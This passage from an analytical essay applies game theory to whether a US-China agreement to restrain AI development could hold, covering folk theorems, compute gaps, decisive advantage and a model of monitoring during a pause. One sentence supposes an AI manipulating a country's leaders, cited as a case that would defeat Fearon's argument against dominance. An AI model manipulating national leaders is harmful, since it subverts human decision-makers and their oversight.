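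With the numbers above and C = 2, D = 1 and F = 4, the condition becomes 10 + *p*/(1 − *p*) > 20 − 17*p*. It is not met at *p* = 0.5, where the two sides are 11 and 11.5, but is met at *p* = 0.6, where they are 11.5 and 9.8. The threshold is about 0.52, so restraint can hold if the chance of AGI is no more than about 48% per round. That limit is about 48% a year if detecting a breach and responding takes one year, and a little over 25% a year if it takes two.

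Few forecasters would put the annual chance of AGI that high for long, so this result looks encouraging, but it depends on a generous assumption about retaliation. Under that assumption, a breach improves the cheat's odds for only one round, after which both sides accelerate and the odds return to 50%. If the cheat kept its 70% chance for the rest of the race, its head start would be worth the full 20 whenever AGI arrived. With the other numbers unchanged, the threshold for *p* would rise to about 0.93, and restraint would fail if AGI had more than a 7% chance of arriving per round. The model is therefore little help in judging the kind of lasting lead Aschenbrenner had in mind.

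Abraham and colleagues also hold *p* constant, and they note that AGI may become more likely as knowledge accumulates. If both governments could foresee the round in which *p* would permanently fall below the threshold, restraint would unravel backward from that round, though uncertainty about the timing could prevent this.

### Why patience may not be enough

In the example of the breach that might win outright, more patience made restraint much easier to sustain, but victory was worth 100 however patient the state was. A permanent victory brings benefits every year, so a more patient state also values it more. The table shows the highest chance of outright victory at which restraint survives, both for a fixed prize of 100 and for a prize of 10 in every round forever, which is also worth 100 when δ is 0.9.

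| δ | Fixed prize of 100 | Prize of 10 per round forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | no limit | 0.22 |

With the fixed prize, a very patient state always complies, because endless restraint is worth more than 100. With the permanent prize, the limit never rises above 2/9. For a prize worth *w* per round, this maximum is (R − P)/(*w* − P). If victory were worth 100 per round, a 3% chance of it would make even the most patient government cheat.

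The RAND model has the same feature, because A and B already stand for the present value of all later benefits. An advantage of 10 a year forever is worth 100 at a discount rate of 10% a year, 200 at 5% and 1,000 at 1%. If the other numbers stay the same, the threshold for *p* rises from 0.52 to 0.74 and then to 0.91. AGI must therefore be less likely in each round for a more patient government to comply. This assumes that *c*, the harm from a reckless race, occurs only once. If the harm would last as long as the benefits of victory, patience raises the present value of both, and the threshold hardly changes.

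In some models, rivals who value the future more have more reason to fight. In the model behind McBride and Skaperdas's laboratory experiment, two rivals compete each round for a prize of 100, and each must spend 30 on arms to protect its share. A fight destroys 30 of that round's prize but eliminates the loser, so the winner takes the whole prize in every later round without having to arm. Fighting is the better choice if the chance of another round is above one third. Threats of later punishment cannot support disarmament here, because the loser of a fight cannot carry them out. *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?* (Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 1996) had already shown that rivals who value the future more can waste more on conflict, and that the waste is greater when conflict is more effective.

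*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND analysis, reached a similar result for AGI. Cooperation between the United States and China brings the most economic growth, but in a single round each country sabotages the other. Repeating the game makes the rivalry worse, the opposite of its effect in Axelrod's tournaments. Adding "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs or the option of a preemptive strike also makes it worse. Conditions for cooperation can appear when the game includes dangers that accumulate for both countries.

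### Folk theorems when the game itself can change

The folk theorem in its usual form assumes that the players face the same game in every round. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced stochastic games, in which today's actions can change the game that the players face tomorrow. In an AI race, the current position might be "roughly level", "America ahead" or "China ahead". (Game theorists call these positions states, which would be confusing here.)

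*A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games* (Dutta, 1995) proved that patient players can sustain a wide range of outcomes in many of these games too. The proof requires that the starting position have no long-run effect on what the players can achieve together or how severely they can punish one another. *Recursive Methods in Discounted Stochastic Games* (Hörner, Sugaya and colleagues, 2011) extended the result to players who see only imperfect signals of each other's actions, again for games in which the starting position stops mattering.

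One way to guarantee this is to require that no single player can stop the game from eventually returning to any position, a property called irreducibility. *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring* (Fudenberg and Yamamoto, 2009) cites a business example in which firms gain know-how from making sales and lose it through forgetting. A leading firm can fall behind again, so its rivals always have some prospect of punishing it later.

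A decisive advantage is the opposite case, an absorbing position, which the game never leaves once it enters. Fudenberg and Yamamoto point out that any one-shot game can be described as the first round of a stochastic game that then moves to an absorbing position, and that absorbing positions allow kinds of backward induction that ordinary repeated games do not. *Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs* (Renault and Ziliotto, 2014) found that the conditions behind all three theorems exclude games with several absorbing positions that have different payoffs. Permanent American dominance and permanent Chinese dominance would be two such positions.

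Renault and Ziliotto also constructed a game in which extra patience can destroy a good outcome. One player can secure half a point per round for itself and nothing for the other, or join an arrangement worth half a point per round to each. In the arrangement, the first player collects everything for a while and then the second collects everything forever. Both will accept it only if the switch comes when the first player has collected exactly half the total value, which requires δ^N = 0.5 for some whole number of rounds N. At a δ of 0.5 this works with one round. At 0.6 no whole number works, and the only equilibrium payoff leaves the second player with nothing. The same happens at most values of δ, however close to 1. This example depends on the exact payoffs, but they built another whose odd behaviour persists when the payoffs change slightly.

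Mutual restraint can still be an equilibrium when one side might win for good, as in the worked examples above when the chance of a winning breach is low. The theorems do not cover such games, but they do show why it matters whether leads last. If the country behind could copy the leader's methods or overtake it later, the lead would not be permanent, and patience would again do much to support restraint.

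### If restraint delays AGI

In the RAND model, the chance of AGI in each round is the same whatever pace the countries choose. Accelerating affects who reaches AGI first and how safely, but not when. This is an odd assumption for the limits the two countries are discussing, because a compute cap or a pause is meant to slow development. If such a limit works, keeping the agreement makes AGI less likely in each round, so the countries can expect more rounds in which to cooperate.

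The model can account for this if *p* is lower once anyone accelerates than it is under restraint. With the earlier payoffs, suppose that AGI has a 60% chance of arriving in each round of a race. If the chance is also 60% under restraint, the agreement fails, because a country that breaches it gains 13.2 and loses only 10.7. But if restraint cuts the chance to 34% or less, the countries can expect enough extra rounds of good interim returns for the agreement to hold. At 34%, the average wait for AGI is 2.9 rounds, compared with 1.7 in a race.

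This result relies on the countries not minding the wait. Let β be the factor by which impatience alone shrinks a payoff one round away, and let M be the average of A and B, which is what each country can expect from AGI under mutual restraint. Delay then makes restraint more valuable only if

C > (1 − β)M.

A round of restraint must gain a country more than it loses by receiving AGI's benefits one round later. With C = 2 and M = 100, β has to be above 0.98. If impatience takes 5% off the value of a payoff each round, waiting a round loses a country 5 and gains it 2, so the delay gives both countries another reason to abandon the agreement. Governments that expect AGI to cure diseases and transform their economies could see a long pause as a large loss even if they trusted each other completely. Those that think AGI would be dangerous even if developed at a careful pace would put M much lower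 and have more reason to wait.

The two countries must also be able to control when AGI arrives. Abraham and colleagues leave other countries and private firms out of their model. In the example, restraint has to lower the chance of AGI from 60% to 34% per round. If developers outside the agreement alone had a 40% chance of building it, Washington and Beijing could not reach 34%, however faithfully they kept their bargain.

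## Would an AI lead be decisive?

Limits on AI would unravel in the way Aschenbrenner described only if one country could gain a decisive advantage. The usual definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who described a decisive strategic advantage in *Superintelligence* (2014) as technological and other advantages large enough to let their holder dominate the world. Restraint could fail with a much smaller lead, since a country that cheats only needs to be far enough ahead to escape punishment.

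Three things have to happen for a lead in AI to give a country either kind of advantage. First, the lead has to grow by itself, most likely because AI systems do more and more of the research that improves AI. Second, the leading country has to turn its better AI into military power that the other cannot resist. Third, the advantage has to last. One step does not guarantee the next. For example, an American laboratory might pull years ahead of its Chinese rivals without helping the US Navy find Chinese submarines.

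### The gap between the two countries

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one index of AI capability. From 2023 to about the end of 2025, the top model on the index was always American, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. For the first months of 2026, Epoch found that the best open-weight models (those anyone can download, the strongest of which are Chinese) were four months behind the best closed ones on average. In November the writer Dan Wang, in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, put the American lead at six to nine months. These estimates compare released models, and the leading American laboratories have stronger unreleased ones, so the real gap may be wider.

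The gap in computing power is much larger. Wang puts US capacity at about seven times China's, and *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts it at about nine times. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres. The estimate is equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much capacity.

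Converting a ratio like that to months makes it easier to compare with the gap in models. The computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Josh You in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. At that rate, a sevenfold lead equals about 25 months of growth, and a ninefold lead about 29.

An American lead of more than two years in computing power has produced a lead of less than one year in models. One explanation, from the AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, is that both countries divide their chips among many companies, while a model's strength depends on how much computing power goes into a single project. The group estimated that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced computing power at the time, OpenAI 5 to 10%, and the Chinese company DeepSeek barely 1%. If China has about a tenth of the world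 total and put all of it into one project, that project would have at least as large a share as OpenAI had then. The ratio of the two countries' computing power may therefore understate what a secret Chinese programme could do.

China is unlikely to close the gap soon by making more chips. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia. Huawei is short of the fast memory that AI chips need, but Epoch calculated that even if it smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

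### Automated AI research

AI systems now write most of the code at the leading laboratories and do a growing share of the research. Parrack argues that this makes computing power more valuable, because a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once. If so, the ninefold American lead in chips should increasingly become a lead in research speed.

Even a short lead could then matter a great deal. Suppose one side automates its research seven months before the other and works four times as fast as a result. By the time the second side automates, the first has made as much progress as it used to make in 28 months. The second side then speeds up too and remains seven months behind by the calendar, but the gap between their systems is four times as large as before. If the second side has fewer chips, it speeds up less, and the gap keeps growing.

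There is only modest evidence so far that AI progress speeds itself up and would let the leader pull away. Epoch found that the best score on its index had risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, whereas self-accelerating research might have made it rise faster over time. In November, Epoch reported that Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 had beaten that trend, which may be a first sign of acceleration or only one unusually good model. *Two Loops* (2026), from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, concluded that the gap between American and Chinese models had narrowed dramatically in 2025, although American companies had far more computing power.

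But people still directed most AI research in those years, and the claim is about what happens when they no longer need to direct it. A straight line on an index built from tests is also weak evidence of steady progress, because nobody knows whether gaining a point near the top of the scale takes as much progress as gaining one near the bottom.

### From better AI to military dominance

The best-known case that a lead in AI would bring military dominance is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. They distinguish two degrees of dominance. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries without disturbing nuclear deterrence, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's critical infrastructure. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would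 escape nuclear retaliation as well. AI might expose missile submarines by making the oceans transparent, locate every mobile launcher, or make missile defence work. They regard superintelligence as a way to speed up all military innovation, and compare a country that alone possessed it to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

Fearon disputes the idea of a strategic monopoly in one of five essays that RAND published with Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*). A disarming strike has to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at almost the same time. Thousands of steps must go right, and nobody can rehearse them. Even if an attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 independent targets, it would have only about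 a 37% chance of destroying them all.

The defender can also respond by building decoys, disconnecting its command systems from outside networks, or smuggling small bombs into the attacker's country if missile defence becomes too good. If the oceans did become transparent, China could put missile submarines in Lake Qinghai, out of reach of American anti-submarine forces, an idea Fearon credits to Andrew Lim.

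Fearon also doubts that wealth created by AI would translate into conquest. North Korea has about 7% of America's population and a minuscule economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. New weapons also take time, because even a brilliant AI design for a drone swarm is no use in a war until someone builds factories and trains forces. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, treat bringing AI into national security organisations as a separate race from inventing it.

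These objections weaken the case for a strategic monopoly more than the case for subnuclear dominance. Cyberweapons don't need factories, and Fearon accepts that if one side could break into its enemy's command systems while protecting its own, this could greatly help its conventional operations, at least for a while. He doesn't know whether this is realistic. He also grants that his argument would fail if an AI could manipulate a country's leaders, though he finds the idea fanciful.

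The other essays in the collection disagree about where the danger lies. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, fears the pace of competition and warns that a state might strike first if it thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent. Sarah Kreps argues that a fast and fairly open race could be safer than a slow one, because the two sides are more likely to miscalculate during a long period in which neither knows what the other has. Karl Mueller of RAND thinks that what leaders believe about AGI matters more for stability than what it can do. His point applies to restraint because a government decides whether to cheat based on its own estimate of the odds. Even if Fearon is right, that would not help if Beijing or Washington thought he was wrong.

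### How long a lead lasts

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a state with a strategic monopoly could use AI surveillance to build a totalitarian regime that nobody could overthrow. Most arguments for a lasting lead are less dramatic. In two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argued that the United States and other democracies could lock in a commanding lead if they tightened chip controls and stopped Chinese laboratories from training models on the outputs of better American ones, a practice called distillation. Anthropic competes with those laboratories, so it has an interest in both measures. It also warned that the opportunity might not last long, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a lead sustains itself.

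AI methods spread through theft, distillation, publication and researchers changing jobs. Most of China's leading laboratories publish the details of their models, according to *Two Loops*. Brundage expects other states to stay close behind the United States by default, limited mainly by their computing power, because frontier companies are years away from being able to keep out sophisticated government hackers. A country that hoped to gain dominance by cheating on an agreement would therefore have to hide its new methods as well as the violation.

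In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sullivan and Feldman (2026) treat how easily breakthroughs can be copied as an open question, and say strategy should depend on the answer. Copying was fairly easy up to 2026. It could become harder if laboratories kept their best systems in-house, where outsiders could not query them, or if a copied method were of little use without a similar number of chips.

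In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, January 2026), Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under Joe Biden, argued that neither country can achieve true dominance in technology. He expects "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which American companies lead in the most advanced models and in computing power, while Chinese companies spread cheaper models around the world and put AI into factories, machines and infrastructure. A lead in one of these areas doesn't automatically bring a lead in the others.

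Kahl's forecast fits the evidence of 2026 well, but it is about AI that improves at roughly its present pace. If automated research made one country's systems far better at everything, including designing robots and running factories, the separate contests would merge into one. His argument therefore depends on the first claim being false, or at least coming true slowly.

### The American nuclear monopoly

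From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. This was about as large a military lead as any modern state has had over a rival, but it did not end the contest with the Soviet Union. The Soviets tightened their hold on eastern Europe, rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy, and blockaded West Berlin for almost a year from June 1948. They tested their own bomb in August 1949, with help from spies inside the American project. A month earlier, the CIA had thought the most probable date was mid-1953.

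The American atomic monopoly achieved so little partly because the arsenal was small. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found in *The Origins of Overkill* (1983) that the United States had nine bombs in July 1946, 13 a year later and 50 in July 1948. Each took a team of 39 men more than two days to assemble, and only about 30 aircraft could carry them. American planners doubted that an atomic attack would stop the Soviet army from overrunning western Europe. The United States invented the bomb years before it had a usable atomic force, and Fearon and Mueller expect a similar delay with AGI.

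The comparison with the American atomic monopoly is misleading in at least two ways. AI may speed up AI research, whereas atomic bombs did not help physicists design better ones, and a laboratory can copy a finished model across its data centres in far less time than it took to build 50 bombs. The United States also never tried to use its monopoly to disarm the Soviet Union, although some Americans urged it to. The case shows that a large lead need not end a rivalry, but it can't show what would have happened if President Truman had used the monopoly to try to end this one.

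An AI lead also looks less decisive because China now has hundreds of nuclear weapons to deter an attack, while the Soviet Union had none in those years.

### The chance that a breach wins outright

If all three claims must hold for a breach to win outright, its chance of doing so, *q*, is at most the product of three probabilities: that the lead grows, that it brings dominance if it grows, and that the dominance lasts if it comes. A government that gave each an even chance would put *q* at 0.125. In the earlier example with a prize of 100, a state with a δ of 0.9 would then keep the agreement, since its limit was 0.19, but a state with a δ of 0.7 would cheat, since its limit was 0.03. At 60% each, *q* is about 0.22 and both states cheat.

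If leads do not grow, a breach gains a head start of some months and *q* is close to zero. A temporary lead then works like a delay in punishment. Restraint can survive a seven-month lead, the average American margin over China, at all three hazard rates considered earlier. It can survive a four-year lead, like the nuclear monopoly, only at the lowest rate, 0.1 a year.

If leads grow but nuclear deterrence survives, deterrence mainly makes the prize for winning smaller. If winning is worth 100 in every later round, a very patient state will keep the agreement as long as *q* is below about 2%. If winning is worth only 6, it will keep the agreement with *q* as high as 40%. Nuclear weapons could make that difference by protecting the loser from conquest. They would be less useful for enforcing the agreement, because hardly anyone would believe a threat of nuclear war over a broken compute cap.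 China could be safe from invasion and still be unable to make the United States return to the limits.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect that a state that saw a rival approaching an AI monopoly would sabotage the project, through cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Sabotage would lower *q* even if all three claims were true. But it works only if the rival detects the project in time, and a state that broke an agreement in secret would be trying to avoid detection.

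The United States would also be more likely than China to win outright by cheating, because it would start with a lead in models and several times the computing power. On these estimates, the United States would be more tempted to cheat, and China would have more to fear from the other side cheating.

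## Does restraint get harder to keep as stakes and computing power grow?

The worked examples so far have mostly kept the payoffs the same from round to round, but the stakes will probably rise as AI improves. Rising stakes make an agreement easier to keep if the value of future cooperation rises as fast as the reward for cheating, and harder if the reward for cheating rises faster.

### When all the payoffs grow together

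Suppose every payoff grows by 20% each round. A state that cheats still gains 2 today, but in the permanent race that follows it loses 2.4 next round, 2.88 the round after, and so on. Each further round multiplies the loss by 1.2 and discounts it by δ, so growth by a factor *g* changes the effective discount factor from δ to δ*g*. A state with a δ of 0.45 would cheat if the payoffs stayed constant, because the critical discount factor is 0.5. With 20% growth, its effective discount factor is 0.54, so it complies. The gain from cheating grows each round, but the later losses grow in proportion, so the state complies in every round.

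Economists have studied this question mostly in cartels, which, like the two governments, have no court to enforce their agreements. *How Should Cartels React to Entry Triggered by Demand Growth?* describes the usual view that growing demand helps a cartel, because the gain from cheating now is small compared with the loss from later retaliation. But a growing market also attracts newcomers, and Vasconcelos (2008), in *Sustaining Collusion in Growing Markets*, showed that the prospect of a new entrant can undermine collusion. The evidence is mixed. Legal American export cartels were more common in growing industries, but an older study suggested the opposite. A two-country AI agreement has a similar problem, because the more valuable AI becomes, the more reason other countries and companies have to build it outside the agreement.

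### Cartels in a boom

Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, modeled colluding firms that face randomly changing demand. A firm gains most from undercutting its partners when demand is high, but the price war that follows will take place in average conditions, so the threat of it is no stronger than usual.

Two firms might each earn 1 in an ordinary period and 2 in a boom, with both kinds of period equally likely. A firm that slightly undercuts the other takes all the sales, so it gains an extra 1 in an ordinary period and 2 in a boom, but this starts a permanent price war in which both earn nothing. If δ is 0.55, losing an average of 1.5 in every later period is equivalent to losing 1.83 today, which deters cheating in ordinary periods but not in booms. The firms can keep their agreement by charging less in booms, so that each earns only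 about 1.57. This reduces the gain from cheating in a boom more than it reduces the loss from a price war, which is then just large enough to deter cheating.

The 1984 working paper *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* also considered a cartel that can choose only between the full monopoly price and open competition, which does worse. In the example, both firms would expect open competition in every boom, so a price war would take away only their profits from ordinary periods. That threat would be worth 0.61, too little to prevent cheating even in an ordinary period, so the agreement would collapse.

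The parties to an AI agreement with an adjustable compute cap could loosen it when the temptation to cheat grows, as a flexible cartel lowers its price in a boom. A complete pause, by contrast, can only hold or fail. The cartel gives up only money by adjusting, but if the temptation to cheat peaks when AI is most capable, loosening the cap then would permit more development when it was most dangerous.

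Haltiwanger and Harrington (1991), in *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior*, replaced the random changes in demand with a regular business cycle and got a different result. Firms still gain most from cheating in a boom, but they find it hardest to collude in a recession, because the profits they would lose in a price war are low. Fabra (2003), in *Collusion with Capacity Constraints over the Business Cycle*, explains why the two results are compatible. When demand changes at random, a boom is also a time when firms expect demand to fall. In both models, collusion is harder to sustain when the future looks poor compared with the present.

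Fabra then showed that limits on production can reverse the result again. If firms have little spare capacity in a boom, they cannot flood the market to punish a cheat, so collusion is harder in booms. A government with no spare chips or trained researchers would likewise struggle to answer a breach.

The evidence from real industries is thin. Rotemberg and Saloner cited railroads in the 1880s, cars in the 1950s and the price of cement in support of their model. *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames* examined manufacturing industries and found little sign of price wars in either booms or recessions. However, prices in high-margin industries moved against the business cycle more than prices in other industries, as Rotemberg and Saloner had predicted.

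### When the temptation outgrows the threat

Suppose the temptation starts at 2 in round 0 and grows by 20% a round, while a permanent race still lowers a cheat's payoff by 2 in each later round. With a δ of 0.9, those losses have a present value of 2 × 0.9/0.1 = 18. The temptation is 17.8 in round 12 but 21.4 in round 13, when restraint fails.

More patience delays this but cannot prevent it. With a δ of 0.99 the threat is worth 198, 11 times as much, yet restraint lasts only until round 26. In general, if the temptation grows by a factor *a* each round and the loss from punishment by a factor *b*, restraint can hold in round *t* only if

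(*a*/*b*)^*t* ≤ δ*b*/(1 − δ*b*).

The right-hand side is fixed. The left-hand side stays at 1 if *a* equals *b*, meaning the payoffs grow together. If *a* is even slightly larger than *b*, the left-hand side eventually exceeds the right-hand side, however large that is.

This calculation is too optimistic because it assumes that the threat is worth 18 until round 13. If both governments foresee racing from round 13 onwards, a state that cheats in round 12 loses nothing, because cooperation was about to end anyway. So both cheat in round 12, and by the same backward induction that undoes an agreement with a known last round, both cheat in round 0, even though the temptation is then only 2 and the threat appears to be worth 18.

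### What can stop the unravelling

The simplest way for restraint to survive is for the temptation to stop growing in time. If the temptation grows by 20% a round for ten rounds and then levels off at 12.4, it stays below the threat of 18, and restraint can last indefinitely. Expecting the temptation to grow doesn't by itself end restraint, as long as the threat is always larger.

Benoît and Krishna (1998), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma that never ends but in which the discount factor δ declines towards 0.5, as if the players kept losing confidence in the future. Mutual cooperation pays 2 each, mutual defection pays 0, and a lone defector gets *x*. If *x* is 5, cooperation requires a δ of at least 0.6. The players know that δ will eventually fall below this, so cooperation unravels from the beginning, even if the drop is extremely remote.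 If *x* is 4, the critical value is 0.5, which δ approaches but never reaches, so sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation. A small difference in the temptation to defect therefore decides the outcome, and whether the game is finite or infinite matters little.

Uncertainty about the breaking point can also help. Suppose the temptation stays at 2 for now, but each round brings a 10% chance of a breakthrough that makes cheating irresistible from then on. Both governments learn of the breakthrough when it happens. Until then, the risk lowers the effective discount factor from 0.9 to 0.81, still well above the threshold of 0.5, so restraint holds. It would hold even if the chance of a breakthrough were as high as about 44% a round. As with an uncertain end date, though, this works only if there is always some chance of another round without a breakthrough.

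Another remedy relies on uncertainty about the rival. In 1982 the economists David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed that rational players can cooperate for most of a long but finite prisoner's dilemma if each thinks there is a small chance that the other is committed to reciprocity. Both then have a reason to avoid provoking each other, and even a player without that commitment has a reason to act as if it had one.

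A rough calculation shows how much doubt this takes. It uses the constant payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a δ of 0.9 and ten rounds after the present one. A government thinks there is a chance *p* that its rival is committed, meaning it will keep to the limits until someone else breaks them. To be pessimistic, the government assumes an uncommitted rival will cheat next round. The government can cheat now, or it can wait and cheat only in the last round unless its rival cheats first. Waiting is better if *p* is at least about 22%. With more rounds to come, a smaller chance is enough.

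Trust based on past restraint becomes more dangerous as the temptation to cheat grows. If the gain from a breach rises by 20% a round and the discount factor δ is 0.9, each round of waiting raises the present value of the eventual breach by 8%. A government with no commitment to restraint would want to look trustworthy for as long as it could, then cheat when it would gain the most. Its rival could therefore infer less from years of good behaviour than it might seem.

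Unravelling also requires the last round to have only one equilibrium. Benoit and Krishna proved in *Finitely Repeated Games* (1985) that, under weak conditions, a long enough finite game can support nearly every outcome the folk theorem allows. The main condition is that each player does better in some equilibria of the one-round game than in others. The players can then promise to finish with a good equilibrium if everyone has cooperated and a bad one if anyone has cheated.

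The stag hunt, with its two equilibria, has this property. Suppose that AI becomes so dangerous that the last two rounds are a stag hunt in which mutual restraint gives each state 3 and mutual racing gives each 1. A state that breaches the agreement in the round before them gains 2, but if the breach leads both states to race at the end, it loses 2 × (0.9 + 0.81), or 3.42, so the agreement survives. One stag hunt round would not be enough, because the cheat would lose only 1.8.

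### Compute that accumulates during a pause

These examples assume that the temptation grows. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) worked out one reason it might grow even while both countries kept an agreement. Gan studied a pause in which neither country improves its AI but both keep adding chips.

Gan's test case is Plan A, a proposal published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the research group cited earlier on national shares of computing power. Its six authors include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (Axios, *First look*, 2026). The group's *AI 2040* describes Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction, and imagines superintelligence arriving in 2040 instead of 2030. In this scenario, the American and Chinese governments reach their agreement in 2029. They stop building more capable systems in 2035, once AI matches the best human experts, and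 resume five years later. During the pause, each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and all training runs take place in audited clusters.

In Gan's model one country leads and the other is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by picking up what the leader has discovered. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy as it closes the gap, and eventually has to rely on its own slower research. Writing *G* for the gap, *a* for the speed of the follower's own research and *k* for the share of the gap that it closes each month by copying, the catch-up time is

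ln(1 + *kG*/*a*)/*k*.

Gan took the six-month lag and a catch-up time of about 12 months from the AI Futures Project. For both to be true, copying has to supply about 81% of the follower's progress at first. The formula assumes the follower's own research proceeds at a constant pace, which simplifies the reasoning, while the full model lets it speed up as compute and capability grow.

Now suppose both countries pause, and the follower secretly resumes work a year later. The gap *G* is the same as on the first day of the pause. But compute has been doubling every six months, and Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so the follower can do its own research twice as fast. It now needs 8.6 months to catch up, or 5.7 if it resumes after two years. Inspectors who compared the two countries' best models would see no change, even though the response window, the time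 the leader has to detect a breakout and react, had shrunk by more than half.

### How much monitoring deters, and how much states will pay for it

Gan's payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, with T at 3.2, R at 2.5, P at 1.0 and S at 0.6. They are based on assumptions about survival, cost and control over the technology. For instance, Gan puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% if both countries pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do.

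If the leader discovers a secret advance in time, it restarts its own programme, and the cheat gets P. Otherwise the cheat gets T. Cheating is therefore not worthwhile if the chance of discovery within the window is at least

(T − R)/(T − P) = 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

This is the same expression as the critical discount factor under grim trigger, which is how much a state must care about later rounds to fear losing them. In this case, the expression gives how likely a state must think it is that the other side will find out before it is too late.

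In the model, discoveries happen at random at a rate of *m* a month, so the chance of one within a window of *w* months is 1 − exp(−*mw*). For this to reach 32%, *m* must be at least 0.383/*w*. With a 12-month window, that is 0.032 a month, or one discovery every 31 months on average. This is a lax standard, because a breakout would still succeed 68% of the time. The agreement would survive only because a one-in-three chance of failure was enough to deter governments from trying. A government that wanted real security against a breakout would need a much higher discovery rate.

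Monitoring also has an upper limit because each country must pay for it. Gan sets the cost at 27*m* per country. Mutual restraint is worth 1.5 more than a race to each country, so neither will accept an *m* above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. The minimum monitoring needed to deter a breakout reaches this limit when the window is 6.9 months long. With a shorter window, that monitoring would cost each country more than it gains from the agreement.

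| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (*m*) | Value of the agreement after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, and the agreement is worth less than that after month 18.9. At month 24 the inspectors could still deter cheating, but both governments would prefer a race to paying for them.

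Halving the cost of monitoring makes the agreement last much longer, through month 31.8. After that, so little of the 36-month pause remains that the leader will restart before a cheating rival could catch up, and the game no longer applies. If the cost doubles, the agreement cannot start. A slow restart also shortens the agreement. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme after discovering cheating, it can sustain the agreement only until month 10.9.

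The other extension comes from safety research. Gan supposes that the follower agrees to do as much safety research as the leader and lets inspectors verify this. In the physical part of the model, that makes a 36-month pause 32% less likely to end in catastrophe. Applying the same cut to the 10% risk in the game raises R from 2.5 to 2.6. Both countries are then less tempted to cheat and willing to pay more for monitoring, so they can tolerate a shorter window. The agreement lasts through month 25.5, although the follower could catch up just as fast as before. Verifying safety research would also cost money, but some of the extension remains if this raises the unit cost of monitoring by less than 27%.

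### Rivals that are nearly equal

In the main example, the agreement has time because the follower has far less effective research capacity of its own than the leader. A follower that does more of its own research slows down less when it has nothing left to copy. The next table shows what happens as the two countries become more alike, with monitoring at its original cost.

| Assumption | Response window at the start (months) | Last month the agreement can hold |
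|---|---|---|
| Six months behind, 81% of progress from copying | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| Six months behind, 61% from copying | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| Six months behind, 41% from copying | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| Six months behind, no copying, equal compute | 4.4 | cannot start |
| Fully equal, a 6-month lead is decisive | 6.0 | cannot start |
| Fully equal, a 9-month lead is decisive | 9.0 | 5.7 |
| Fully equal, a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.0 | 12.4 |
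| Fully equal, an 18-month lead is decisive | 18.0 | 22.8 |

When the two countries are fully equal, the window needs a different definition, because a country that cheats moves ahead on the first day. Gan therefore defines it as the time the cheater needs to build a decisive lead, with the lead measured in months of progress at full speed.

This result goes against the intuition that arms control is easiest between equals. Parity may well make it easier to agree on terms, since neither side has a lead to protect, but it leaves both sides less time to respond. If monitoring cost half as much, a window of 3.5 months would be enough, so even a follower with equal compute that is six months behind could enter an agreement. Whether close rivals can pause at all may therefore depend on cheap, fast inspection.

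The date also depends on the expected outcome of an open race. If the leader would end up with 55% of the control over the technology instead of half, the date moves from month 18.9 to month 10.8. The follower gains less from an agreement that preserves this division, so it is more tempted to break out.

### When the race is extremely dangerous

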